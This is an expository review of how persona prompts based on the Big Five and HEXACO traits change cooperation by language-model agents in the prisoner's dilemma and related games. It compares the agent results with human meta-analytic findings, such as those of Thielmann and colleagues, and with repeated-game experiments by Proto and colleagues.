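# How assigned personas change cooperation and defection among language model agents

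## The games, the personality traits and the agents

A language model agent is a language model that makes a series of decisions in a game or task, each based on a prompt and a record of what has happened so far. Since 2023, researchers have given such agents personalities and observed whether they cooperate or defect in games that psychologists and economists have long used with people. An agent's persona is the personality or character assigned to it, by whatever method.

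Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can earn more at the other's expense by defecting. The first agent's instructions describe it as cooperative and trusting, and the second's as competitive and skeptical. The outcome depends on whether the first agent keeps trusting the second. Both descriptions come from an experiment in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), where the agents played against simple fixed programs rather than each other.

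### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Sakai and colleagues used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Two cooperators earn 3 points each (R, the reward) and two defectors earn 1 each (P, the punishment). When only one player defects, the defector earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). Any two-player game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. It is the smallest social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

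In a single round, if the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more points either way, so a player can tell that it strictly dominates cooperation without knowing anything about the opponent. If both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

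The game in *Words or Deeds?* (2026), where people played six rounds against agents with personas, does not follow this order. Its payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and 0, so players earned no more from mutual defection than from being the lone cooperator. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls a weak prisoner's dilemma: defection never earns less than cooperation, but against a defector both give the same payoff. The players could also talk before each move. Cooperation rates from this game and from Sakai's therefore do not measure the same thing.

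In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's earlier moves, and four strategies are the usual reference points. Always cooperate and always defect make the same move every round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The last two are forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with players who cooperate.

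Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, the totals come out as follows.

| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | Always defect | 9 | 14 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 10 | 10 |

Against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5, and then both players defect for nine rounds, earning one point each per round. The defector wins 14 to 9, and the score is the same against grim trigger. But the defector would have scored 30 against either strategy by cooperating throughout.

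If the trusting agent in the opening example always cooperates and the competitive agent always defects, the match ends 0 to 50. If the trusting agent instead cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, the match ends 9 to 14. The two versions of the trusting agent differ in exploitability, which is how often an agent keeps cooperating with a partner that defects. The version that always cooperates scores only 9 points less than the one that copies, but its opponent scores 36 points more.

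Tit for tat and grim trigger differ in whether they forgive a defection. If an opponent defects only in round three, tit for tat defects in round four and then returns to cooperation, and both players finish with 29 points. Grim trigger defects in all seven remaining rounds, and if the opponent starts defecting too, both players earn one point a round from then on.

A high cooperation rate doesn't reveal which of these strategies an agent resembles. Always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger all cooperate for ten rounds when they play one another. *NetworkGames* (2025), a study that paired agents of 16 personality types in every combination, includes the same observation about tit for tat playing a copy of itself. An agent that trusts its partner can be distinguished from one that only reciprocates only if the partner defects at some point. Sakai and colleagues therefore ran their agents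 against always defect and a program that moved at random, as well as the three cooperative strategies.

Repetition does not make cooperation rational when the players know which round is last, according to a well-known argument called backward induction. In a ten-round game, both players defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument applies in theory to Sakai's agents, whose prompt gives the number of rounds. People mostly do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. This works well against a tit-for-tat partner. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth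 earns 32 points, while the partner earns 27.

The argument for constant defection fails if the players don't know when the game will end. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, a player who always cooperates against grim trigger can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is 1/2 or more. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), so a larger temptation payoff T means the game must be expected to last longer for cooperation to do as well.

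In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat became famous by winning it, then winning a second tournament whose entrants had all seen the first results. Later researchers found that this success was partly due to how Axelrod set up the contest, and that rankings can change with the payoffs or the grouping of the contestants. Tit for tat is still a useful benchmark for an agent's behavior, but there is no reason to treat it as the correct way to play.

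### Four other games

The prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same role and a yes-or-no choice. Personality researchers also use games with amounts of money, unequal roles or larger groups. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies of personality in six games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the others matter here. Three give the players unequal roles, and one extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group.

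In a public goods game, each of N group members decides how much of an endowment to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number between 1 and N and splits it equally among the members. With four players and a multiplier of two, a player gets back only half of each coin they contribute, so each player earns most by keeping everything, while the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

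In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with another player, who has no say. The game resembles a donation to charity. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, a purely self-interested dictator has no reason to share.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down a low offer gives up their own share to punish the proposer. Take-it-or-leave-it salary offers have the same form.

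In the trust game, one player sends some money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player chooses how much to return. Researchers use the amount sent to measure how much the first player trusts a stranger, and the amount returned to measure how trustworthy the second player is.

People are only moderately consistent across these games. Thielmann and colleagues put the typical correlation between a person's behavior in one game and in another at around .40. A persona that raises an agent's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore leave its offers in the ultimatum game largely unchanged.

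### The traits and their questionnaires

A personality trait is a relatively stable pattern in how someone feels, thinks and acts. It makes a behavior more or less likely, but does not determine whether it occurs on any one occasion.

The most widely used personality model, the Big Five, has five traits. Openness is interest in new experiences and ideas, conscientiousness is organization and self-discipline, and extraversion is sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness is compassion, trust and cooperativeness, and neuroticism is the tendency toward worry and other negative emotions.

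Psychologists measure these traits by asking people about themselves. EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* page reproduces a typical questionnaire, with 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who...". Respondents rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One statement that counts toward agreeableness is "Assumes the best about people". For statements that count against the trait, such as "Is suspicious of others' intentions", the scorer reverses the rating, so a 5 becomes a 1. A person's score for a trait is the average across its statements.

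HEXACO, the main rival model, has six traits. It grew out of studies in which people rate themselves or others on personality adjectives from their language, and researchers look for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Early studies, mostly of small sets of English words, found five groups, but larger sets from many languages yielded six (Ashton and Lee, 2009, *The HEXACO–60*). The added trait is honesty-humility, which means being fair, sincere and unwilling to exploit others even when one could. A sample statement on UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* page describes being very nice to a person one dislikes in order to get something from them, and agreeing with it lowers the honesty-humility score.

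HEXACO also defines agreeableness differently. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe high scorers as people who forgive wrongs, judge leniently, compromise and keep their temper. So honesty-humility bears on what people do when they could safely exploit someone, as a dictator can, while HEXACO agreeableness bears on how they react to being treated badly, as when a responder receives a low offer or a cooperator's partner has just defected.

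Big Five agreeableness overlaps with both HEXACO agreeableness and honesty-humility. Ashton and Lee found that it correlated at .57 with the first and .41 with the second among 464 students, and at .51 and .34 among 734 adults. Two studies of "agreeable" agents may therefore have assigned different characters, depending on which personality model the researchers used. Self-descriptions are also imperfect but informative. Students' self-reported scores on the six HEXACO scales correlated at between .47 and .62 with ratings by close acquaintances.

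The dark factor, or D, is the tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' expense. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, treat it as the common core of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and similar traits, much as general intelligence is thought to underlie performance on many different tests. Their definition includes the beliefs people use to justify themselves, such as that the world is a competitive jungle or that stupid people deserve what they get. Using answers from more than 165,000 participants, they reduced a set of statements about twelve dark traits to questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 items, again with a five-point scale. D overlaps considerably with low honesty-humility, and psychologists disagree about how much the two differ.

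### Agents and persona prompts

In the study by Sakai and colleagues, each agent is a language model that receives a text from a program. The text gives the two permitted moves, the four payoffs and the number of rounds, and says that the objective is to get as many points as possible in the long run. The model replies with a move. The program scores the round, adds both moves and both scores to a history, and sends the whole text again, with the history, for the next round. This history is the agent's only record of play, and nothing carries over from one match to the next. Because a model's replies vary somewhat from run to run, the researchers played 100 matches of ten rounds for each condition and averaged the results. They did this with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

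Running this procedure without a persona gives the model's default cooperation rate. To assign a persona, researchers most often add a persona prompt, a passage in the agent's instructions that describes its character. They can also alter the model's internal activations as it runs. The persona prompt in Sakai's study lists a score from 1 to 5 for each Big Five trait and describes each score in words. If agreeableness is 4.5 or above, the prompt describes the agent as "highly cooperative and trusting", with a strong priority on harmony and other people's well-being. If it is 1.5 or below, the prompt describes the agent as "highly competitive and skeptical", confrontational and inclined to put self-interest first. The agent is then instructed to make choices that feel natural for someone with this profile.

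Other researchers write shorter or blunter prompts. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), where agents decide whether to pass on news, each Big Five trait is set to either high or low. The agents in *Words or Deeds?* were copies of GPT-4o instructed to be extremely high in one trait, maximize their score, and show the trait in their talk and decisions without naming it. Experts who did not know which trait each agent had been assigned rated its expression at 4.53 to 4.80 out of 5, so the personas were at least recognizable.

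Behavior that recognizably fits a persona isn't necessarily human-like. Sakai's prompt calls the agent "highly cooperative", and the game then offers a move labeled "Cooperate", so an agent that picks it may be doing little more than following an instruction. Human questionnaires are somewhat circular in the same way, since the 44-item Big Five Inventory asks people whether they like to cooperate. But experimenters don't give participants their scores before the game and ask them to act accordingly. The agent is also told to collect points, which conflicts with the instruction to be cooperative when it plays against a defector. In games where the choice is a sum of money, such as the dictator game, the agent has less opportunity to match a word in the prompt to the name of a move.

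In people, these traits are modestly linked to cooperation, and the links come from dispositions the players had before they saw a questionnaire. The same links might not hold when a researcher assigns the trait to an agent.

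## How personality predicts cooperation in people

The most complete evidence on personality and cooperation in people is the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues. They tried to gather every English-language experiment that recorded adults' personality traits and their choices in one of six games. They searched databases, asked 385 researchers for missing results, appealed for unpublished data, and stopped collecting in November 2018. The 770 studies they found cover 152,077 people, 51 traits and 3,523 effects, and more than half of the effects were previously unpublished.

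Most participants were in their twenties. They typically filled in a questionnaire about themselves and then made a single decision in a laboratory, usually paired with one other person. Thielmann and colleagues counted a choice as prosocial if the player cooperated in a dilemma, gave or returned money, or accepted an offer in the ultimatum game. For each trait, they averaged the correlations between people's scores and their prosocial behavior, after correcting for the imprecision of the questionnaires. The correction is modest, raising the average correlation for honesty-humility from .17 to .20.

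Social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own, has the highest correlation, at .26. Guilt proneness, the tendency to feel bad about one's own wrongdoing even when nobody else knows of it, is next at .22, followed by honesty-humility at .20. The correlation is .12 for Big Five agreeableness and .10 for HEXACO agreeableness, and about zero for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. The most negative correlations are −.18 for sadism and −.16 each for psychopathy, greed and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation for personal gain).

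The top two figures should be discounted somewhat. Researchers usually measure social value orientation by asking people to choose between hypothetical ways to divide money or points with someone else. That task is nearly a game itself, so part of the .26 may come from the similarity between the two tasks. In 19 of the 24 samples behind the guilt figure, people played the same role, deciding how much to return in a trust game. Honesty-humility has neither problem, because its figure comes from 80 samples across all six games and the trait is measured with questions about everyday behavior.

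A correlation of .20 is typical in personality psychology, and it leaves most of the variation in behavior unexplained. If honesty-humility and prosocial behavior were both normally distributed, about 56% of people in the upper half for the trait would also be in the upper half for prosocial behavior, compared with 44% of people in the lower half. Noise in single decisions lowers the correlation only slightly. People who play the same game on two occasions are fairly consistent, with correlations of .70 to .80 between the two, and correcting for this noise would raise .20 to only about .23.

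### Differences between games

The averages hide large differences between games and between the roles within them. The table gives Thielmann and colleagues' correlations for five traits.

| Game and role | Honesty-humility | Big Five agreeableness | HEXACO agreeableness | Social value orientation | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | .26 | .16 | .11 | .32 | −.20 |
| Trust game, second player (trustee) | .22 | .13 | .11 | .40 | −.20 |
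| Social dilemmas | .18 | .07 | .08 | .28 | −.16 |
| Trust game, first player (trustor) | .11 | .09 | .09 | .27 | −.16 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | .09 | .08 | .06 | .24 | −.04 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | .02 | .07 | .12 | −.03 | −.02 |

Honesty-humility has a correlation of .26 with behavior among dictators but only .02 among responders. Big Five agreeableness also predicts behavior best in the dictator game, and its correlation drops to .07 in social dilemmas. The correlation for HEXACO agreeableness varies little across games, from .06 to .12. The two HEXACO figures for trustees are each based on only seven samples, compared with 43 for the honesty-humility figure for dictators.

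The social dilemma row combines the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma, in which people draw on a shared stock that partly regrows. Thielmann and colleagues list the three games separately in the *Supplemental Materials accompanying the manuscript “Personality and Prosocial Behavior”*. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation correlates at .20 with honesty-humility, .07 with HEXACO agreeableness and .05 with Big Five agreeableness. The last figure is fairly secure because it comes from 27 samples with 5,624 people, and results vary between samples no more than expected by chance. So when Sakai and colleagues set an agent's Big Five agreeableness and had it play the prisoner's dilemma, they used a trait that only very weakly predicts people's cooperation in that game.

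Researchers often assign extreme personalities to language models, so it helps to estimate how much extreme people would differ. Suppose that half of all players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. With a correlation of .05, each standard deviation of agreeableness then adds 2.5 percentage points to a person's chance of cooperating. Someone two standard deviations above the average would cooperate about 10 points more often than someone two standard deviations below it. For honesty-humility, with a correlation of .20, the gap would be about 40 points. These estimates are rough because they assume that the relation stays linear at extremes where few people are found. If an agreeable persona and a disagreeable one differ by 60 or 80 points in the prisoner's dilemma, the effect is in the same direction as in people but several times as large.

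### When a trait shows in behavior

Thielmann and colleagues explain the differences between games by what each game allows a player to do. They argue that a trait can affect behavior only where the situation provides an opportunity to express it, which they call an affordance. They name four affordances: a chance to exploit someone, a chance to respond to what someone has done, a conflict between short-term and long-term interests, and dependence on another person whose choice is still unknown.

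The most important opening is the chance to exploit someone, which exists whenever a player can gain at another's expense and is greatest when the other player can't retaliate. Dictators can exploit recipients freely, as can trustees deciding how much to return. Proposers are more constrained because the responder can veto their offer. Responders can't exploit anyone, because accepting an offer pays both players and rejecting it pays neither. Honesty-humility is an unwillingness to exploit people, so the account predicts high correlations for dictators and trustees, a low one for proposers and none for responders, which matches the table. The type of game explains 71% of the variation among the honesty-humility correlations.

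The traits that affect cooperation depend on the situation. When players can respond to each other's earlier conduct, forgiving and vengeful people can act differently. When players must move before knowing the other's choice, differences in trust matter. When they must choose between immediate gain and keeping a good relationship, self-control and conscientiousness should influence the choice.

Thielmann and colleagues predicted which traits would matter in which games before they analyzed the data. They had preregistered a set of predictions that did not spell out the four openings, and later refined some and added others. Of the 33 traits they tied to at least one opening, 27 had a statistically significant correlation with prosocial behavior across the games, compared with only three of the 18 traits they tied to none. This is good support for the general idea, but most of it comes from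 traits tied to the opening for exploitation. Nine of the ten traits with the largest correlations involve concern for other people's welfare regardless of how those people behave.

The evidence for the other three openings was weaker. Self-control had a correlation of .03 and conscientiousness had a correlation of zero, and neither was noticeably more predictive where short-term and long-term interests conflict. A propensity to trust predicted how much people sent in the trust game (.16), as expected, but it also predicted how much dictators gave (.13), even though dictators don't have to trust anyone. Forgiveness had its highest correlation (.16) among dictators, although the recipient has done nothing to forgive.

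Thielmann and colleagues suggest that overlap between traits produced some of these unexpected results. People who care about others also tend to expect kindness from them, so a trust questionnaire partly measures concern for others. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because researchers can always attribute an unexpected correlation to some related trait. Thielmann and colleagues examined each trait separately, so testing the explanation would require measuring several traits in the same people and separating their effects.

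Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Psychologists call a situation strong when it pushes nearly everyone toward the same behavior, and weak when it leaves people free to follow their inclinations. A dictator is in a weak situation, while a proposer is in a much stronger one because the responder can reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing. Thielmann and colleagues point out that personality matters most in weak situations, as one would expect even if exploitation had no special role.

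Their analysis of temptation helps distinguish the two explanations. They measured how much a dilemma tempts players to defect with an index, *K* = (R − P)/(T − S), which divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A lower *K* means more temptation. The average in the human studies was 0.4. Sakai's payoffs also give (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, so those agents faced about as much temptation as people did on average. The payoffs in *Words or Deeds?* give (2 − 0)/(3 − 0), or 0.67, so defection was considerably less tempting there.

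Considerate traits predicted cooperation more strongly when people had more to gain by defecting. Honesty-humility correlated with cooperation at .19 in the more tempting games (*K* below 0.4) and .15 in the less tempting ones, and social value orientation at .33 and .26. Machiavellianism and competitiveness showed the opposite pattern, with weaker correlations in the more tempting games (−.10 and −.05) than in the less tempting ones (−.22 and −.17). A strong temptation to defect should have weakened the effect of both kinds of trait, so the strength of the situation can't fully explain these results. However, the evidence on manipulative traits is thin, since the −.22 for Machiavellianism comes from only four samples.

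The account also includes the motives through which a chance to exploit or retaliate affects behavior, such as getting more for oneself, getting more than the other player, or making the outcome equal. A narcissistic responder has conflicting motives, because accepting a low offer brings in money but rejecting it stops the proposer from getting more than the responder. Thielmann and colleagues therefore expected narcissism to have no overall effect on responders, and they found a correlation of .00. The results for inequality aversion also fit fairly well. Its correlation is .22 among dictators, who can make the outcome equal, and .08 among trustors, who usually start out equal with their partner and can only disturb that. But the motives made no difference to the predictions for 21 of the 27 traits considered here, so the meta-analysis hardly tests their role. Some researchers, including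 Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie in 2016, have instead altered the games to isolate a motive.

### Two meanings of agreeableness

The results for responders also show why HEXACO agreeableness and Big Five agreeableness are not interchangeable. HEXACO separates not exploiting people (honesty-humility) from not retaliating against them (agreeableness), and each trait correlates most strongly with prosocial behavior in a different role. Among responders, the correlation is .02 for honesty-humility and .12 for agreeableness, the highest of any trait in that role. Among dictators, it is .26 for honesty-humility and .11 for agreeableness. The Big Five combine both tendencies in one agreeableness scale, which correlates weakly with prosocial behavior in every game.

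The evidence for this division is much stronger for honesty-humility than for agreeableness. The correlation for HEXACO agreeableness is almost the same among responders as among dictators, although it should have been clearly higher among responders, who react to someone else. The type of game explained none of the variation in agreeableness correlations. One reason may be that Thielmann and colleagues could not separate reactions to generous treatment from reactions to selfish treatment, and accepting a fair offer does not require forgiveness.

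Some defenders of the Big Five deny that honesty-humility is a separate trait. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the standard Big Five questionnaires, argued in 2008 that it corresponds to two components of their agreeableness scale, straightforwardness and modesty. If they are right, the Big Five already includes honesty-humility, but the agreeableness score mixes it with other components. The game results fit both views, since both imply that the full agreeableness scale should predict behavior less well than honesty-humility does. Agreeableness on McCrae and Costa's questionnaire has a correlation of .12 across games, compared with .18 and .21 for honesty-humility on the two HEXACO questionnaires that Thielmann and colleagues compared.

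The choice of questionnaire can matter as much as the choice of personality model. According to the supplement, agreeableness has a correlation of .21 when researchers measure it with the Big Five Aspects Scale, as high as the correlation for honesty-humility. On the other Big Five questionnaires it lies between .08 and .13. Thielmann and colleagues also checked nine other traits, and none of their correlations varied significantly with the questionnaire. Two persona prompts for "high agreeableness" may therefore describe rather different people even if both come from Big Five questionnaires, and a study that uses one tests only that description.

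### Openness and conflicting studies

In an earlier meta-analysis, also titled *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019) found a larger role for openness. They used raw data from 15 experiments with 2,482 people, but their results on traits come from the 12 experiments with suitable questionnaires, which had 2,235 participants, all students. They scored each participant's choice from 0 (fully selfish) to 1 (fully prosocial), estimated the effects of several traits at once, and allowed average generosity to differ between experiments.

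Agreeableness and openness predicted prosocial behavior, with coefficients of .12 and .14. Without the two experiments that used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into types, the coefficients rose to .16 and .23. Extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism had no clear effect. Kline and colleagues had expected openness to predict prosocial behavior, reasoning that open people are more willing to trust others and less prejudiced.

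These coefficients are not correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the figures of Thielmann and colleagues, who also found an effect of openness. They reported a correlation of .07 across 164 samples, and .04 in the prisoner's dilemma. The two sets of results differ on whether openness matters as much as agreeableness. Roughly half of the participants in Kline and colleagues' trait analysis came from three experiments by one research group, which used HEXACO. For those participants, Kline and colleagues used HEXACO's narrower agreeableness scale in place of the Big Five one, and they left out honesty-humility because the other experiments lacked data on it. This may have understated the effect of agreeableness relative to openness. Both effects remained when Kline and colleagues removed any single experiment, but that check doesn't remove all three HEXACO experiments at once.

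The larger meta-analysis gives the better estimate of the effect's size, but even that estimate, .07, is a small problem for the theory of openings. Thielmann and colleagues tied openness to none of the four openings, and their account doesn't explain why an interest in new ideas should make people more generous.

Individual experiments on personality and cooperation give inconsistent results. In the experiments listed by Kline and colleagues, agreeableness had a significant positive effect in only four and a significant negative effect in none. Extraversion had a significant positive effect in some and a significant negative effect in others. Small effects and small samples produce this kind of inconsistency. An experiment needs about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 1,600 for a correlation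 of .07. The 12 experiments with trait results had between 52 and 531 participants.

Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which makes the problem worse. In the data of Thielmann and colleagues, the correlation for honesty-humility is .22 in published results and .17 in unpublished ones, and for Big Five agreeableness it is .14 and .10. Experiments on agents have a different weakness. A researcher can run a language model through thousands of matches for little money, so nearly any effect of a persona, however slight, can reach statistical significance. Judging whether it resembles the human effect therefore requires comparing their sizes.

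Results also vary across human experiments by more than sampling error. For honesty-humility, Thielmann and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new experiment would usually lie between .08 and .32, depending on the game and other features of the design. For Big Five agreeableness, the range is .02 to .21. A correlation of .15 for either trait in an agent study would be well within the human range.

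### Playing for money and playing for nothing

Language model agents play for points they can't exchange for anything. If personality affected human cooperation only when people had something to lose, the human findings would be a poor standard for judging agents.

Hypothetical games could inflate the correlation between questionnaire answers and behavior in the games, because people may want to look good in both. They could also hide differences between people, because nearly everyone may act generously when it costs them nothing. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, and Thielmann and colleagues cite one by Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2011) among them. According to Kline and colleagues, its participants were less generous in a prisoner's dilemma with real payoffs than in a hypothetical one. Kline and colleagues found no effect of payment on average generosity in their own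 data, but they had only 15 experiments to compare, so their estimate is compatible with a sizable effect in either direction.

A drop in average generosity would not necessarily change the effect of personality, because everyone could become less generous by about the same amount. Thielmann and colleagues compared how strongly 28 traits correlated with behavior in hypothetical and paid games. The figures below are from their supplement and cover seven of these traits.

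| Trait | Hypothetical games | Paid games |
|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | .25 | .26 |
| Honesty-humility | .21 | .19 |
| Big Five agreeableness | .14 | .11 |
| HEXACO agreeableness | .10 | .10 |
| Narcissism | −.17 | −.07 |
| Psychopathy | −.26 | −.11 |
| Machiavellianism | −.29 | −.13 |

Only the correlations for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism differed significantly between hypothetical games and games with real money, and all three were more than twice as strong in the hypothetical games. Thielmann and colleagues attribute this to the wish to look good. Some people play down their dark traits in the questionnaire and then claim to be generous in a game that costs them nothing, which strengthens the correlation. They are less willing to act generously when the money is real. The exact figures could easily change, because the comparison includes only ten hypothetical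 samples for narcissism, seven for psychopathy and five for Machiavellianism.

For honesty-humility and both kinds of agreeableness, the lack of real stakes is a weak reason to reject a comparison between people and agents. The partner may be a bigger difference. Thielmann and colleagues excluded every experiment in which participants knew they were playing against a computer, whereas Sakai's agents played only against fixed programs. In about a third of the human studies, experimenters misled participants, for instance by passing off a program as another person. This had no systematic effect on the correlations, which differed significantly for only three of the 36 traits tested. But the misled participants still believed that somebody would gain or lose by their choice, and whether an agent has any reason to treat its partner the same way depends on how its prompt is worded.

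For dark personas, hypothetical games match an agent's situation more closely than games played for real money. A Machiavellian agent that plays for points should be compared with people who have nothing at stake. Among them, the effect of Machiavellianism on cooperation is −.29, much stronger than the −.13 found when people play for real money.

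## Personality in repeated games and in groups of similar people

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns more than cooperation, so people who understand the game and still cooperate give up part of their payoff. In a repeated game, cooperating may earn them more in the long run, because a partner may cooperate in return. Kind people and shrewd people can then both cooperate, so a trait that predicts cooperation in a single round may not predict it in a repeated game.

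Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used payoffs that make the strategic motive easy to calculate. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points; if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

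Against a partner who plays tit for tat or grim trigger, a player who also reciprocates can expect 192 points over the match, while one who always defects can expect 125. Against a partner who always defects, the reciprocator can expect 87 points and the defector 100. Reciprocating therefore earns more as long as more than about 16% of partners reciprocate too, so even a player who cares only about money should open with cooperation unless nearly everyone else always defects. The temptation to defect was also weaker than usual, with a *K* index of 0.61 for these payoffs, compared with 0.4 in the average human study and in Sakai's game.

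Neither altruism nor reputation building seems to be enough to explain how people cooperate. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) tested both explanations by comparing one-shot games with repeated games of fixed length. In the reputation model, selfish players cooperate early on so that their partners will keep cooperating. That model didn't fit behavior in either kind of game, and the altruism model couldn't explain behavior in the repeated games.

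Personality appears to matter for the opening move. In *Personality and Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2014), John Kagel and Peter McGee studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length. According to Proto and colleagues, they found that agreeableness was significantly related to cooperation in the first round of a match, when players don't yet know how their partner behaves. Proto and colleagues' own experiment follows people through dozens of matches, so we can see how such an effect changes as they gain experience.

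### Sorting people by trait

The working paper of the same title (2016) describes the experiment in detail. The 792 participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick, came to a laboratory on two days. On the first day they solved 30 visual puzzles from the Raven test, a standard measure of reasoning ability, and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers then ranked them on intelligence, agreeableness or conscientiousness, and invited the upper and lower halves to separate sessions on the second day. They did not tell participants how they had formed the groups.

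Most sessions had 10 to 18 people. A computer paired them anonymously and gave everyone a new partner after each match. Play usually lasted 45 minutes in total, and participants earned money for every point. In other, mixed sessions, the researchers spread high and low puzzle scorers evenly instead of separating them.

The table shows how often people cooperated over whole sessions of the prisoner's dilemma with the 75% chance of continuing.

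| Sessions | People | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | 66 | 69% |
| Low intelligence | 64 | 43% |
| High agreeableness | 56 | 67% |
| Low agreeableness | 58 | 55% |
| High conscientiousness | 62 | 59% |
| Low conscientiousness | 60 | 75% |
| Mixed | 110 | 65% |

These averages count every decision equally, so sessions with more rounds weigh more. They also conceal very different paths over time.

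### Intelligence and slips

The two intelligence groups began with similar cooperation rates, but the high scorers eventually cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40%. A difference in kindness is unlikely to explain the gap. When Proto and colleagues asked participants whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it felt nice, the groups gave similar answers.

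A version with shorter matches also suggests that the high scorers were responding to incentives. When the chance of another round was only 50%, average cooperation was 39% among high scorers and 28% among low scorers, and cooperation rose over time in only one of the eight sessions. With matches this short, reciprocating earns more than always defecting only if more than about 38% of partners reciprocate. By the last five matches, an estimated 40% of the high scorers were reciprocating and 60% were always defecting. The two strategies earned almost the same, so the high scorers had little incentive to reciprocate.

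Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the longer matches to errors in carrying out a strategy. They count a defection as an error if it comes straight after a round in which both players cooperated. Such a defection gains 2 points immediately but risks losing 23 in each later round. They compare these errors to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Only 2.5% of choices after mutual cooperation were errors, but people with low puzzle scores made more of them.

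Small differences in error rates add up because either player can end the cooperation. If each player slips 2% of the time, a pair has a 96% chance of cooperating through the next round, compared with 81% if each slips 10% of the time. A player whose partner has just defected may also be warier of the next partner.

To test this explanation, the researchers chose further games after seeing the first prisoner's dilemma results. In two of them, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, players gain nothing by breaking a good arrangement, even in the short run. High and low scorers kept to their arrangements about equally well in both. In a third game, where breaking the arrangement brought a quick gain, low scorers again broke it more often. This is good evidence that intelligence matters most when a small immediate gain competes with a larger later loss.

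Slips can't explain the whole gap, though. By the last five matches of the longer version, an estimated 44% of the low scorers were always defecting, compared with 4% of the high scorers. This was a settled strategy, and low scorers who used it could expect about 29 points per round, while reciprocators could expect about 36. Proto and colleagues therefore attribute part of the gap to differences in how well people find the most profitable strategy.

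### Why the effect of agreeableness faded

The effect of agreeableness followed the opposite course. In the first round, before anyone had seen how a partner behaved, the agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the disagreeable ones. A gap of that size between the upper and lower halves corresponds to a correlation of about .13, which is small but nearly twice the .07 that Thielmann and colleagues report for Big Five agreeableness in social dilemmas.

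Proto and colleagues also estimated the effect for individuals, using data on 526 of the prisoner's dilemma players. The odds of cooperating in the first round were 4.5 times as high for the most agreeable person as for the least agreeable, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 16. At a ratio of 4.5, if the least agreeable person had an even chance of cooperating, the most agreeable would have an 82% chance. Intelligence had no clear effect on this first choice.

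The ratio for agreeableness was only 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the statistical model, across all the opening moves that people made with successive partners in the longer version. This was no longer distinguishable from no effect, while the ratio for intelligence was at least 17. Agreeable and disagreeable groups both cooperated more as the session went on, and the difference between them became small.

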